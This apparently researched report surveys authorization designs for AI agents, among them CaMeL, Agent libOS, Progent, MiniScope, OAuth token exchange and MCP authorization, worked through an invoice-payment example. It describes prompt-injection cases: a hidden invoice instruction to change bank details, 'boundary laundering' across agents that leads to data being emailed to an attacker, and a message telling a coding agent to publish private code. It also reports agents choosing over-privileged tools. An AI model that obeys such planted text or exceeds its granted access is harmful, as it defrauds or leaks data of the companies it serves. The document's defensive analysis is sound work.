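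Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the Usenix Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in a mailing-list thread also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, admired the paper but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension to the model. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the earlier proofs of impossibility were too limited because they looked only at how permissions were arranged. Such an analysis misses revocation by a forwarder, which depends on how the forwarder handles messages. Miller and Shapiro have the stronger argument in theory, but Leichter's complaint is still a useful warning to anyone buying a token system, because the protection depends on extensions that somebody has to build.

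### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Capability tokens restrict which resources an agent can use, but an agent with the right token can still put the wrong data into a request. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to address this problem. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

CaMeL uses a language model in two roles. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program, without seeing any untrusted data. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, but can't use tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

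The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capability tokens let their holder use a resource. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies and allows or blocks the call.

For the invoice agent, the privileged model might write a plan to read an invoice, extract the amount, look up the vendor's bank account and submit the payment. A hidden instruction to "update our bank details" can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the invoice. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong amount, so a policy could require the account number to come from the vendor register and the amount to match the purchase order.

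Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). *AutoDojo* (2026) reports results on three of these areas for CaMeL and for DRIFT, a defence that derives limits on tool use from the task. Across five models and both defences, the standard attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, and *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks at most 4.4%. The standard attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence.

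The protection can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With no attack under way, defended agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of their tasks, depending on the model and the defence, while undefended GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7%. One likely reason in CaMeL's case is that the planner must choose its steps before it sees the data. If an invoice refers to "the revised terms attached", for example, the task may need a step that the planner could not have known to include.

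Completion rates during attacks are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the task needs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's contents. No defence could enable the agent to complete that task, so the results without attacks are a better guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

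### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that agents that each run CaMeL correctly can still be vulnerable together. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They also planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

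The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator then put the summary into its written request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator's requests as trusted instructions, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that sent the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

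Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is tiny, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the need for multi-CaMeL than the benchmark is. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the reduction was smaller for stronger models.

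A restart could cause the same kind of laundering within a single agent. If instance 7 saves notes from an invoice and its replacement reads them as instructions, untrusted text has become trusted. To prevent this, the platform would have to save CaMeL's tags with the notes and keep the notes away from the new planner.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tools. It maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules about the order of steps. For example, the finance manager could require every path that ends in a payment to check the delivery records first. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows it to the planner, which can try again. The check is deliberately cautious and may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still has to check facts that emerge only while the plan is running, such as the amount on an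 invoice.

Other projects track data in more detail. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, which tracks both the secrecy and the trustworthiness of data as an agent works. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and runs it on AgentDojo's tasks. Zhou and Zhang explain that its machine-checked proofs establish limits on how far protected inputs can affect what an outsider observes. The proofs apply to the language's formal model, so their guarantees still depend on someone labelling the real data correctly.

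Retraining the model doesn't alter these policies, because ordinary software enforces them. A new privileged model may still write worse plans, and CaMeL will carry out a bad plan if no policy forbids it.

### Agent libOS: tokens that survive a restart safely

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds capabilities into the software that runs agents. Agents can now write their own tools, start other agents and save their state for later use. Zhang's rule is that an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it is permitted to do. Writing a new payment tool, for example, doesn't give an agent permission to pay.

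Each capability in Agent libOS specifies a resource, the permitted operations, who issued it and who holds it. It can also have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Agents never handle it as text. Before an operation goes ahead, the software requires all of the following:

1. The process that made the request is still active.
2. It has a suitable capability.
3. The operation is within the limits for the current task.
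4. A fixed policy or a person allows it.
5. Enough of the budget remains.
6. The request goes through one of the system's controlled operations.

An agent needs the capability for an action even when a person has approved it, and it must stay within its assigned task even when its capabilities would allow more. An agent that starts another can pass on its capabilities only unchanged or in a narrower form.

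Zhang describes how Agent libOS handles permissions when a copy starts from a saved state. Suppose the platform saves instance 7 at 10:00, when the instance has permission to edit the vendor register and a single-use permission to pay invoice 2207. The finance manager revokes the first permission at 10:30, and the platform starts a new copy from the saved state at 11:00. Agent libOS compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any that have expired or been revoked. It also removes permissions with a limited number of uses, so the copy can't make a second payment. The copy's budget comes out of its parent's remaining budget.

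Agent libOS takes a similar precaution after a crash by marking an unconfirmed payment as unknown and not resending it automatically. It may check the payment's status with the payment system if a developer has set up a way to do so.

In Zhang's main test, the software completed all 33 tasks safely. It allowed none of 119 unauthorised effects and wrongly blocked none of 119 legitimate ones. Zhang also ran 42 trials with a real language model. In one set of 12, every trial was safe and completed its task. Another set compared two ways of showing tools to the model, and 13 of 15 trials were fully correct with each method. The results are encouraging for a prototype, but Zhang designed both the system and the tests, and says that the real-model results describe only the setup he tested.

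Agent libOS also controls only what passes through it. If a payment password were left within an agent's reach, the agent could use it to bypass Agent libOS. Zhang does not claim that the system prevents prompt injection or matches the isolation of an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the hardware.

None of the six conditions directly concerns the model version, so the new model in month three could use any capabilities the process kept, unless the finance manager had made her approved list a policy under the fourth condition.

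## Least privilege and fitting permissions to the task

A token for one invoice, or a limit for one task, protects the company only if somebody knows beforehand what the task needs. That is hard to know when an agent decides its steps as it works. An invoice might cite a purchase order that the agent is allowed to read, or a contract in a folder that nobody thought to include in its permissions.

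*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared the tools listed in advance plans with the tools agents used when nobody was attacking them. The plans covered 91.5% of the calls, but 15.1% of the runs used at least one tool that the plan left out. Allowing only the planned tools blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks, and about 10% of attacks still succeeded.

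*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading language models estimated the permissions a task needed. The models left out some necessary permissions and included others that were sensitive or unused. Making the models more cautious would reduce the number of sensitive or unused permissions they include, but they would probably leave out more necessary ones.

### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

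Designers often apply least privilege after an agent has chosen a plan, by removing the permissions that the plan doesn't use. Zhou and Zhang argue that it should also guide the choice of plan. Their condition is:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal and q is the quality the user requires. Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach g with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the agent already has. The agent should pick a plan from Π_q(g) that needs no permissions outside G.

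Suppose a vendor sends a scanned invoice. The agent can read it with text-recognition software on the company's own server, or send it to an outside document service. Both plans then need to check the purchase order, delivery record and vendor register before preparing and submitting the payment. With invented accuracy figures, they compare as follows:

| | Local plan | Outside service |
|---|---|---|
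| Invoices read correctly | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Permissions needed from the existing 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Further permissions needed | none | send invoices to the service |
| Fits the current grant | yes | no |

If the finance manager requires 98% accuracy, both plans are accurate enough, but only the local one stays within the agent's permissions. If she requires 99%, only the outside service is accurate enough, and the agent would need one more permission to use it. The agent could then ask for that permission, offer a less accurate result or ask her what she prefers.

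Software that only trims permissions would miss the better option, even though the company could have paid the invoice without sending it to anyone. Given the outside-service plan, the software would correctly report that the plan needs all seven permissions.

The condition can't be used to choose between two plans that both meet it. If the original grant had included sending files to any website, both plans would have met the condition. In that case, Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing how much access and disclosure each plan involves, its cost, and the effort it requires from the user.

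An agent may also have to explore before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising limited exploration first and actions later. The invoice agent could start with permission to read the invoice and related records, and get permission to pay only after it has settled on a plan. It would still be exposed to malicious text while exploring, but it couldn't yet spend money.

### When there is no smallest grant

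Even with a fixed plan, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. He called one grant smaller than another only if the other allows everything it does. Under this definition, two grants can each allow something the other doesn't, even though both are enough for the task and no smaller grant would be.

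Either of two permissions is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations across ten services, including writing data. The other, Google's read-only option, covers 565 operations across 27 services. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the narrower one.

Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. He built the tasks from the tables, so the figures don't show how often agents have this problem in practice.

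Permissions with the same privilege score can differ greatly in how much access they give. For one Microsoft Graph task, one permission option reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept particular requests) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, 4. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right when one option risks leaks and the other risks damage, because the better choice depends on the company's priorities.

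### How specific a permission can be

A designer can restrict an agent at several levels, much as Malik and colleagues' five checks did. For the invoice agent, the levels might be:

| Level | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The agent can reach the finance platform but not the payroll platform. |
| Tool | It can use the payment tool. |
| Function | It can submit payments but not cancel them. |
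| Parameter | It can pay only invoice 2207, and at most €4,150. |
| Context | It can pay only after the delivery record shows that the goods arrived. |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a level for data, which limits how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. An instance checking whether an account number matches the register could receive "yes" or "no" instead of the number.

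Many systems stop at the second level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call. An agent with the payment tool can then pay any amount the payment system accepts.

More specific rules catch more attacks but also flag more harmless calls. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, checks on the plan's tools and their order stopped 80.6% of malicious calls, and limits on each tool's scope caught another 7.1%. Adding those limits did not block any more harmless tasks, but it raised the share of harmless calls flagged from 10.1% to 17.3%.

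Specific rules can also be lost before they reach the service that should enforce them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential for sending email. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still deliver the summary to Bob. Either the service has to receive the restriction, or another component has to enforce it before the request reaches the service.

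### Rules on tool calls: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between an agent and its tools. It enforces a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and the values the agent enters. One rule might allow `submit_payment` only when the invoice is 2207 and the amount is at most €4,150. The checker applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks anything that no rule allows. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

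Progent lets people write fixed rules that apply to every task and that narrower policies can't override. Writing a separate policy by hand for each task would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request, which Progent assumes is honest. The model then proposes changes to that policy as the agent learns more.

The danger is that malicious text will influence those changes. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′ and applies the change automatically only if:

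A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy determines which tool calls are allowed. When a change to the policy is proposed, a program called an SMT solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the current one forbids. If so, the change needs approval.

Suppose the first policy lets an instance read any purchase order. Once the instance has matched invoice 2207 to order 881, the model proposes limiting access to that order, and Progent applies the change. If a hidden instruction then causes the model to propose adding permission to edit the vendor register, Progent pauses and requests approval before applying the change.

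Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an older model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They automatically approved every request for more access, to simulate a careless user:

| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (ten agent scenarios) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo would have needed approval. The first policy provided most of the protection. With no later changes to it, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

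Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several acceptable ones. An inflated invoice that stayed within the rules would also need no extra permission. If the first policy is too broad, a guarantee that it will not expand gives little protection.

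### Permissions from a plan or from trusted information

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's proposed plan instead. MiniScope groups tool calls under permissions, some of which include others, and then calculates a low-cost set that covers the plan. In its simplest form, a calculation of this kind is:

minimise Σ c_p x_p, where each tool call has at least one granted permission that covers it

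Here x_p is 1 if the system grants permission p and 0 if not, and c_p is the weight assigned to that permission. Suppose a plan reads and closes a purchase order. The permissions to read and to close have weights of 1 and 3, while the permission to manage all purchase orders has a weight of 6. The calculation selects the first two, for a total weight of 4, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve the result.

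The answer depends on the plan and the costs. An agent that chose the outside document service would get permission to use it if the user agreed. Xu also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique, so the chosen costs may settle a question differently than the user would have. MiniScope's evaluation used tasks based on ten popular applications, and the system reportedly adds 1–6% to the time an agent takes.

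Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), derives its policy from the purpose of the task and from trusted information. The language model that writes the policy receives the user's request, for example, but not an email from a stranger. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, which includes written reasons that an expert can check. Conseca separates trusted from untrusted text much as CaMeL does.

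Conseca, like CaMeL, struggles with tasks whose details appear only in untrusted text. If the finance manager asks the agent to "do what the vendor's email asks", the policy writer must either guess and grant broad permissions or block useful steps. Zhou and Zhang suggest distinguishing text that settles a detail within a grant from text that would widen the grant. For example, the agent can use an invoice to identify which of the company's purchase orders to check, but not as authorisation to pay a new account.

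### Showing the agent what its permissions cost

Progent and MiniScope can limit an agent's permissions, but they may not encourage it to prefer a less powerful tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving permissions a visible price. An agent has a small set of permissions for free and can borrow others, up to a limit its owner sets. Borrowing draws on a budget that slowly refills, and the agent loses borrowed permissions when their time or the budget runs out.

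The cost per minute is:

s × Σ h w

The sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is, for example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Repeated requests increase h, and the multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions.

The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. For a session with one of these properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system never allows a session to have all three. A session keeps a property after the corresponding permission ends, because the agent may remember what it read.

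Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to fix a public program. If it reads the code first, borrows write access only for the repair and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. In a second example, the agent receives a malicious message with instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private collections before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from publishing anything.

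These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, so they don't show that real agents would behave this way. The rule would also conflict with the invoice agent's normal job, which includes reading vendors' messages, seeing bank details and making payments. The company would have to make an exception or split the job between two sessions. One could read the invoice and pass only checked fields, such as the amount and order number, to the other, which would make the payment.

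A budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but an agent can make a fraudulent payment in a moment. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either banning irreversible actions outright or requiring separate approval for them.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later tested whether privilege labels change an agent's choices. They ran eight models on 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones. All six tools could complete the task, but the ordinary ones failed on the first call and worked on the second.

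The researchers added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool, gave the model an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry first, or did both. They enforced nothing. With both, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose most for Qwen3.5-397B:

| Given to the model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
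|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly made the model try the ordinary tools once before turning to a powerful one. Labels about response time didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the models, so the information about privilege seems to matter. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction and labels together.

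The scenarios favour an agent that retries, because a second call always works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks with nothing extra, largely because it reported the errors and stopped. In a real company, that might be the right response to a broken payment system. The experiment supports using labels and instructions together for many models, but even in the best result in the table, the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so something outside the model still has to enforce the limits.

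### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

Most of these systems require a person's approval when an agent needs more access. This works badly if people approve nearly everything. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so that figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does show how they could become so. Suppose the finance manager gets 100 requests a day and one in 500 is malicious. She would get one bad request every five days, and approving everything would be correct 99.8% of the time. The zero attack rate that Shi and colleagues achieved with human review depended on somebody examining the policies closely, which is hard to keep up under these conditions.

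One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping the calls that carry out one decision. If the manager approves paying invoice 2207, she shouldn't have to separately approve preparing the payment. With grouped calls, the owner in the simulated attack on the coding agent would see one request for 22 private collections instead of 22 requests. A request that large is much easier to recognise as strange when the task was to summarise a few messages.

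Another remedy is to predict the user's answer to a permission request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant should share in various situations. Their system combines a language model that learns from a user's earlier choices with a method that looks for users who made similar choices.

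The system predicted 85.1% of users' decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the user, and a history of one to four requests raised it by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions and left the other decisions to the user.

These results are encouraging for low-risk data, but a wrong answer about a credit card matters more than one about a favourite film. The reported precision of 92.8% probably refers to predicted approvals. If so, the user would have refused about seven of every 100 requests that the system approved. Participants also often allowed too much or too little, so a system that copied them perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The study covered data sharing in imagined situations, so it is weak evidence for letting a similar system approve payments.

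### Confining the tools

A rule on tool calls controls what the agent requests, but the tool may do something else. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to programs, called MCP servers, that provide tools. According to *AgentBound* (2025), these servers run with full trust and inherit broad access to the computer. A tool for reading invoices might therefore be able to read payroll files too.

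AgentBound requires each server to declare in a manifest what it needs, such as access to files or the network. Separate software, AgentBox, then stops the server from using anything else. An attacker can't remove these limits just by changing the agent's prompt, because the limits apply to the server.

The method depends on an accurate manifest. If the developer of the invoice reader requests unnecessary network access and the company accepts the request, AgentBox will allow it. A general permission to use the network may also be too broad, because a server that needs to reach one website could send data to another.

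Skills, which are packages of reusable instructions and code, can also have more permissions than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) identified excessive permissions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills in real use (9.6%). It restricted these skills by changing the steps they could take, so that unnecessary actions ran 88.56% less often while legitimate tasks still worked.

### Which limits survive a new instance or model

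Limits based on an instance's task usually still fit after a restart, because the replacement instance has the same task. They are less likely to keep fitting if they are based on a plan, because a new model may choose a different one.

| Method | What the limit is tied to | New instance | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The task and the values in each call | Survives if the platform saves the current policy | Survives, but a new policy writer may write different rules |
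| MiniScope | The proposed plan | Survives while the plan stays the same | Needs a new calculation if the plan changes |
| Conseca | The task and trusted information | Survives if both stay the same | Survives, but a new policy writer may write different rules |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner's limits and the session's history | Survives only if the history moves with any saved notes | The limits survive, but the new model may respond differently to costs |
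| Permission prediction | The user's earlier choices | Survives | Survives, although the choices may reflect trust in the old model |
| AgentBound | The tool server | Survives | Survives until the server's needs change |

History matters in elastic least privilege because a replacement may load notes containing bank details its predecessor read. If the platform treats the replacement as a new session with no sensitive data, the ban on dangerous combinations fails.

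Shi and colleagues found that Progent still reduced attack success when they replaced the agent's model and kept GPT-4o as the policy writer. The rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. When they changed the policy writer instead, the rate stayed below 5% with every model they tried, but only the best model brought it down to 1%. A company that replaces both models at once should therefore test the new policies as well as the new agent.

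In month three, a rule that limits payment for invoice 2207 to €4,150 would apply to the new model from its first request. But if the rule doesn't also require a delivery record, the new model could still pay €4,150 for goods that never arrived.

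## Delegation to sub-agents and how it is withdrawn

A limit on the payment for invoice 2207 does little good unless it still applies when the invoice agent hands the job to another agent. Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay the €4,150 invoice before an early-payment discount expires. Instance 7 takes the request, checks the purchase order and the delivery record, and starts a sub-agent to submit the payment and wait for confirmation. The sub-agent then contacts the payment system for the first time.

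The grants that lead from the manager through instance 7 to the sub-agent form a delegation chain. The payment system has to determine who wanted the payment, which program requested it and how much that program may spend.

### Impersonation and delegation

The quickest way to make the payment is to let the sub-agent use the manager's access. Many online services follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the program presents to the service. Instance 7 could keep the manager's token and pass it to the sub-agent, and the payment system would accept it.

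Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this kind of arrangement impersonation. One party gets another's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from that other party there. The server can still narrow the impersonator's access by limiting the token to certain permissions, a short time or a single use. But even a narrow token hides who is acting. The log would show that the manager paid invoice 2207 at 10:04, even if the impersonator paid it.

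Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth suits agents poorly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program then calls one service. Agents often act hours after the user consents and call several services in a row. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged therefore tend to replay the user's token or fall back on broad API keys.

With delegation, the sub-agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both it and the manager. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, recommends that agents stop impersonating users and use delegation instead.

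### Exchanging one token for another

Jones and colleagues' standard, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. For invoice 2207, the exchanges could go like this:

1. Instance 7 sends the authorization server two tokens. The "subject token" identifies the manager, and the "actor token" identifies instance 7. It also specifies where it will use the new token and which permissions, called scopes, it wants.
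2. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a token that names the manager and instance 7.
3. Instance 7 makes a second exchange for its sub-agent. It presents the token from step 2 with the sub-agent's credential, and asks for fewer permissions. It gives the sub-agent only the result.
4. The sub-agent presents its token to the payment system, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the scope.

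In simplified form, the sub-agent's token contains these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent/7/payer",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent/7" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "payments:submit",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

The first `sub` is the person whose authority the sub-agent is using. The outer `act` (for "actor") is the sub-agent, and the `act` inside it is instance 7, which came earlier in the chain. The token works only at the payment system (`aud`, for "audience") and expires at 10:15.

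The scope is not limited to invoice 2207 or €4,150, so this token alone would let the sub-agent submit any payment. Vivek Vuppala's article in Biometric Update points to a companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which can specify one action on one resource. The payment system would have to interpret and enforce those details.

Jones and colleagues leave many decisions to whoever runs the authorization server. The actor token is optional, and the server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. If the server doesn't authenticate the program making the exchange, a thief can trade a stolen token for new ones. A single request for two scopes at two services covers both scopes at each service, so instance 7 should get a separate token for each service.

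Services also identify the actor in different ways. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that many infer the actor from the client ID, the name under which a developer registered the software. If the manufacturer registered its whole agent platform once, the invoice agent and the payroll agent would share a client ID. His draft standard would identify each actor by a name and the organisation or system that assigned it, with an optional label such as "ai_agent". The draft is an individual proposal and doesn't specify who may act for whom.

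McGuinness recommends that services check the person and the current actor together for sensitive access. In the manufacturer's access matrix, the invoice agent can close purchase orders but the manager can't. A service that checked only the agent would let her close an order by asking the agent to do it. If it checked only the manager, the sub-agent could do everything she can.

The payment system should rely less on the inner `act`. McGuinness warns that the server issuing the latest token may not have authenticated the earlier actors, so their names are mainly useful for reconstructing the delegation chain afterwards.

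### Each step must be no wider than the last

Delegation is safe only if nobody can pass on more than they have. If S₀ is the set of actions the manager may delegate, S₁ the set instance 7 receives and S₂ the set the sub-agent receives, the attenuation rule is:

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

| Holder | Permitted payments |
|---|---|
| Finance manager | Submit or cancel any company payment |
| Instance 7 | Submit payments for invoices in its own queue |
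| Sub-agent | Submit one payment for invoice 2207, at most €4,150 |

The authorization server has to enforce this rule through its own policy, because the token exchange standard allows narrower tokens but doesn't require them. Under the rule, the server checks each grant only against the one above it, so two sub-agents could each receive permission to spend the same €4,150.

A sub-agent that needs more access than its parent can grant has to ask a person. South suggests using Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends the request to the manager's phone with a description of the action. The agent can do other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents working at full speed, for much the same reason that the manager can't confirm 400 payments a day.

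Inside one company, the authorization server can compare the sets because it issued all the tokens and knows what each scope means. The comparison gets much harder when the chain leaves the company. Suppose the sub-agent looking for a missing delivery note asks a haulier's tracking agent, which in turn asks a warehouse's agent. Otsuka and colleagues identify two obstacles:

- **No widely deployed format for the chain.** The warehouse needs proof of every step back to the manufacturer, but no common token format carries a chain that it can verify cryptographically.
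- **No shared vocabulary of scopes.** The manufacturer might call a permission "deliveries:read" and the haulier might call it "tracking.basic". If the second also covers customers' addresses, it is wider than the first, but software cannot tell that from the names.

The warehouse may also have no reason to trust the manufacturer's authorization server. Otsuka and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that prohibits agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorization.

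South compares two ways to narrow permissions along a delegation chain. With token exchange, the parent asks a central server for each narrower token. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but every delegation has to wait for the server. With macaroons and similar tokens, the parent can add restrictions by itself. This suits agents spread across many organisations, but the tokens are harder to withdraw because nobody had to register them.

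### Proposals for agents

Tobin South also led an earlier paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Zhou and Zhang group it with proposals that use identity protocols to link users, agents and scopes.

SAGA, another surveyed design, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. It also checks whether tokens are still valid and limits the number of requests. The haulier's agent could accept a first message from the invoice agent and still refuse to discuss another customer's delivery.

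The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses signed credentials to tie authority to particular calls. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) classes it as a scheme for delegation chains and notes that it does not define exactly which agents lose authority when someone withdraws one delegation.

Zhou and Zhang explain how these three designs work but don't report test results for them, so their survey gives little basis for choosing between them.

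South's OpenID Foundation paper is a review and a list of open problems, so it has no system to test. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. These methods may fall short when agents work across organisations, act long after the user has left or start their own sub-agents.

The current access rules for the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP) are in its specification *Authorization* (2026), revised in July. Authorization is optional in MCP, but developers who support it over the web have to follow rules about tokens. The client, which makes requests for the agent, must name the server where it will use a token. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

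That last rule prevents a simple form of impersonation. If the invoice agent calls an MCP server that submits payments, the server must get its own token for the payment system and can't forward the agent's. South pointed out in 2025 that MCP did not fully standardise how the server gets this second token, and that developers often built their own solutions.

An agent can request extra permissions while it works. If its token lacks a scope needed for a request, the server should refuse the request and list the required scopes. The client should then ask for those scopes together with all the ones it requested before. This preserves permissions that other tasks need, but a long-running instance can accumulate more and more of them. The authorization server can refuse a request for more scopes, and the platform could start a new instance for each task so that permissions don't build up across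 tasks.

Tabata (2026) says in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July revision of MCP clarifies established OAuth practices without introducing fundamentally new concepts. For example, clients must now check which authorization server sent a response if the response identifies the server. This helps companies that already run OAuth, but the revision still doesn't define a format for delegation chains.

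Before that revision, Otsuka and colleagues had listed several weaknesses in MCP. An agent that authenticated to a server could use every tool on it, and nothing tied a tool call to the consent that justified it. The July specification lets a server require particular scopes for particular operations, so a careful developer can avoid the first weakness. MCP's wide use shows that developers find it practical, but is weak evidence that it controls delegation well.

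### Should a copy inherit its parent's permissions?

If the sub-agent is an exact copy of instance 7, the attenuation rule would let it have all 12 of instance 7's permissions, because every set is a subset of itself. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since if the manager trusts the invoice agent's competence, she has the same reason to trust the copy. Withholding a permission may also achieve little if the copy can ask instance 7 to act for it.

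The case against giving a copy all of its parent's permissions is stronger. A copy starts out the same as its parent but soon reads different text. If it reads a malicious email while looking for a delivery note, all 12 permissions are at risk, even though the task needs only two. The number of programs with risky permissions also grows quickly. If each of the 40 instances started three copies with full permissions, 160 programs could edit vendors' bank details.

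It is safer for a copy to ask instance 7 to act than to inherit instance 7's permissions, because instance 7 and the payment system can each refuse the request. That protection weakens if instance 7 trusts everything the copy sends.

Automatic inheritance would also make permissions harder to withdraw. If a copy can make payments only because it is a copy, the manager may have no separate grant to cancel. A sensible default is for a copy to start with no permissions and receive a recorded grant for its own task. Agent libOS lets a parent pass on its permissions unchanged, but a company could reasonably forbid that for dangerous operations.

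A replacement for a crashed instance differs because it takes over the whole job and may need all 12 permissions. The platform can reissue them after checking the current grant. No published experiment seems to compare these policies, so the recommendation is based on argument.

### How long access continues after withdrawal

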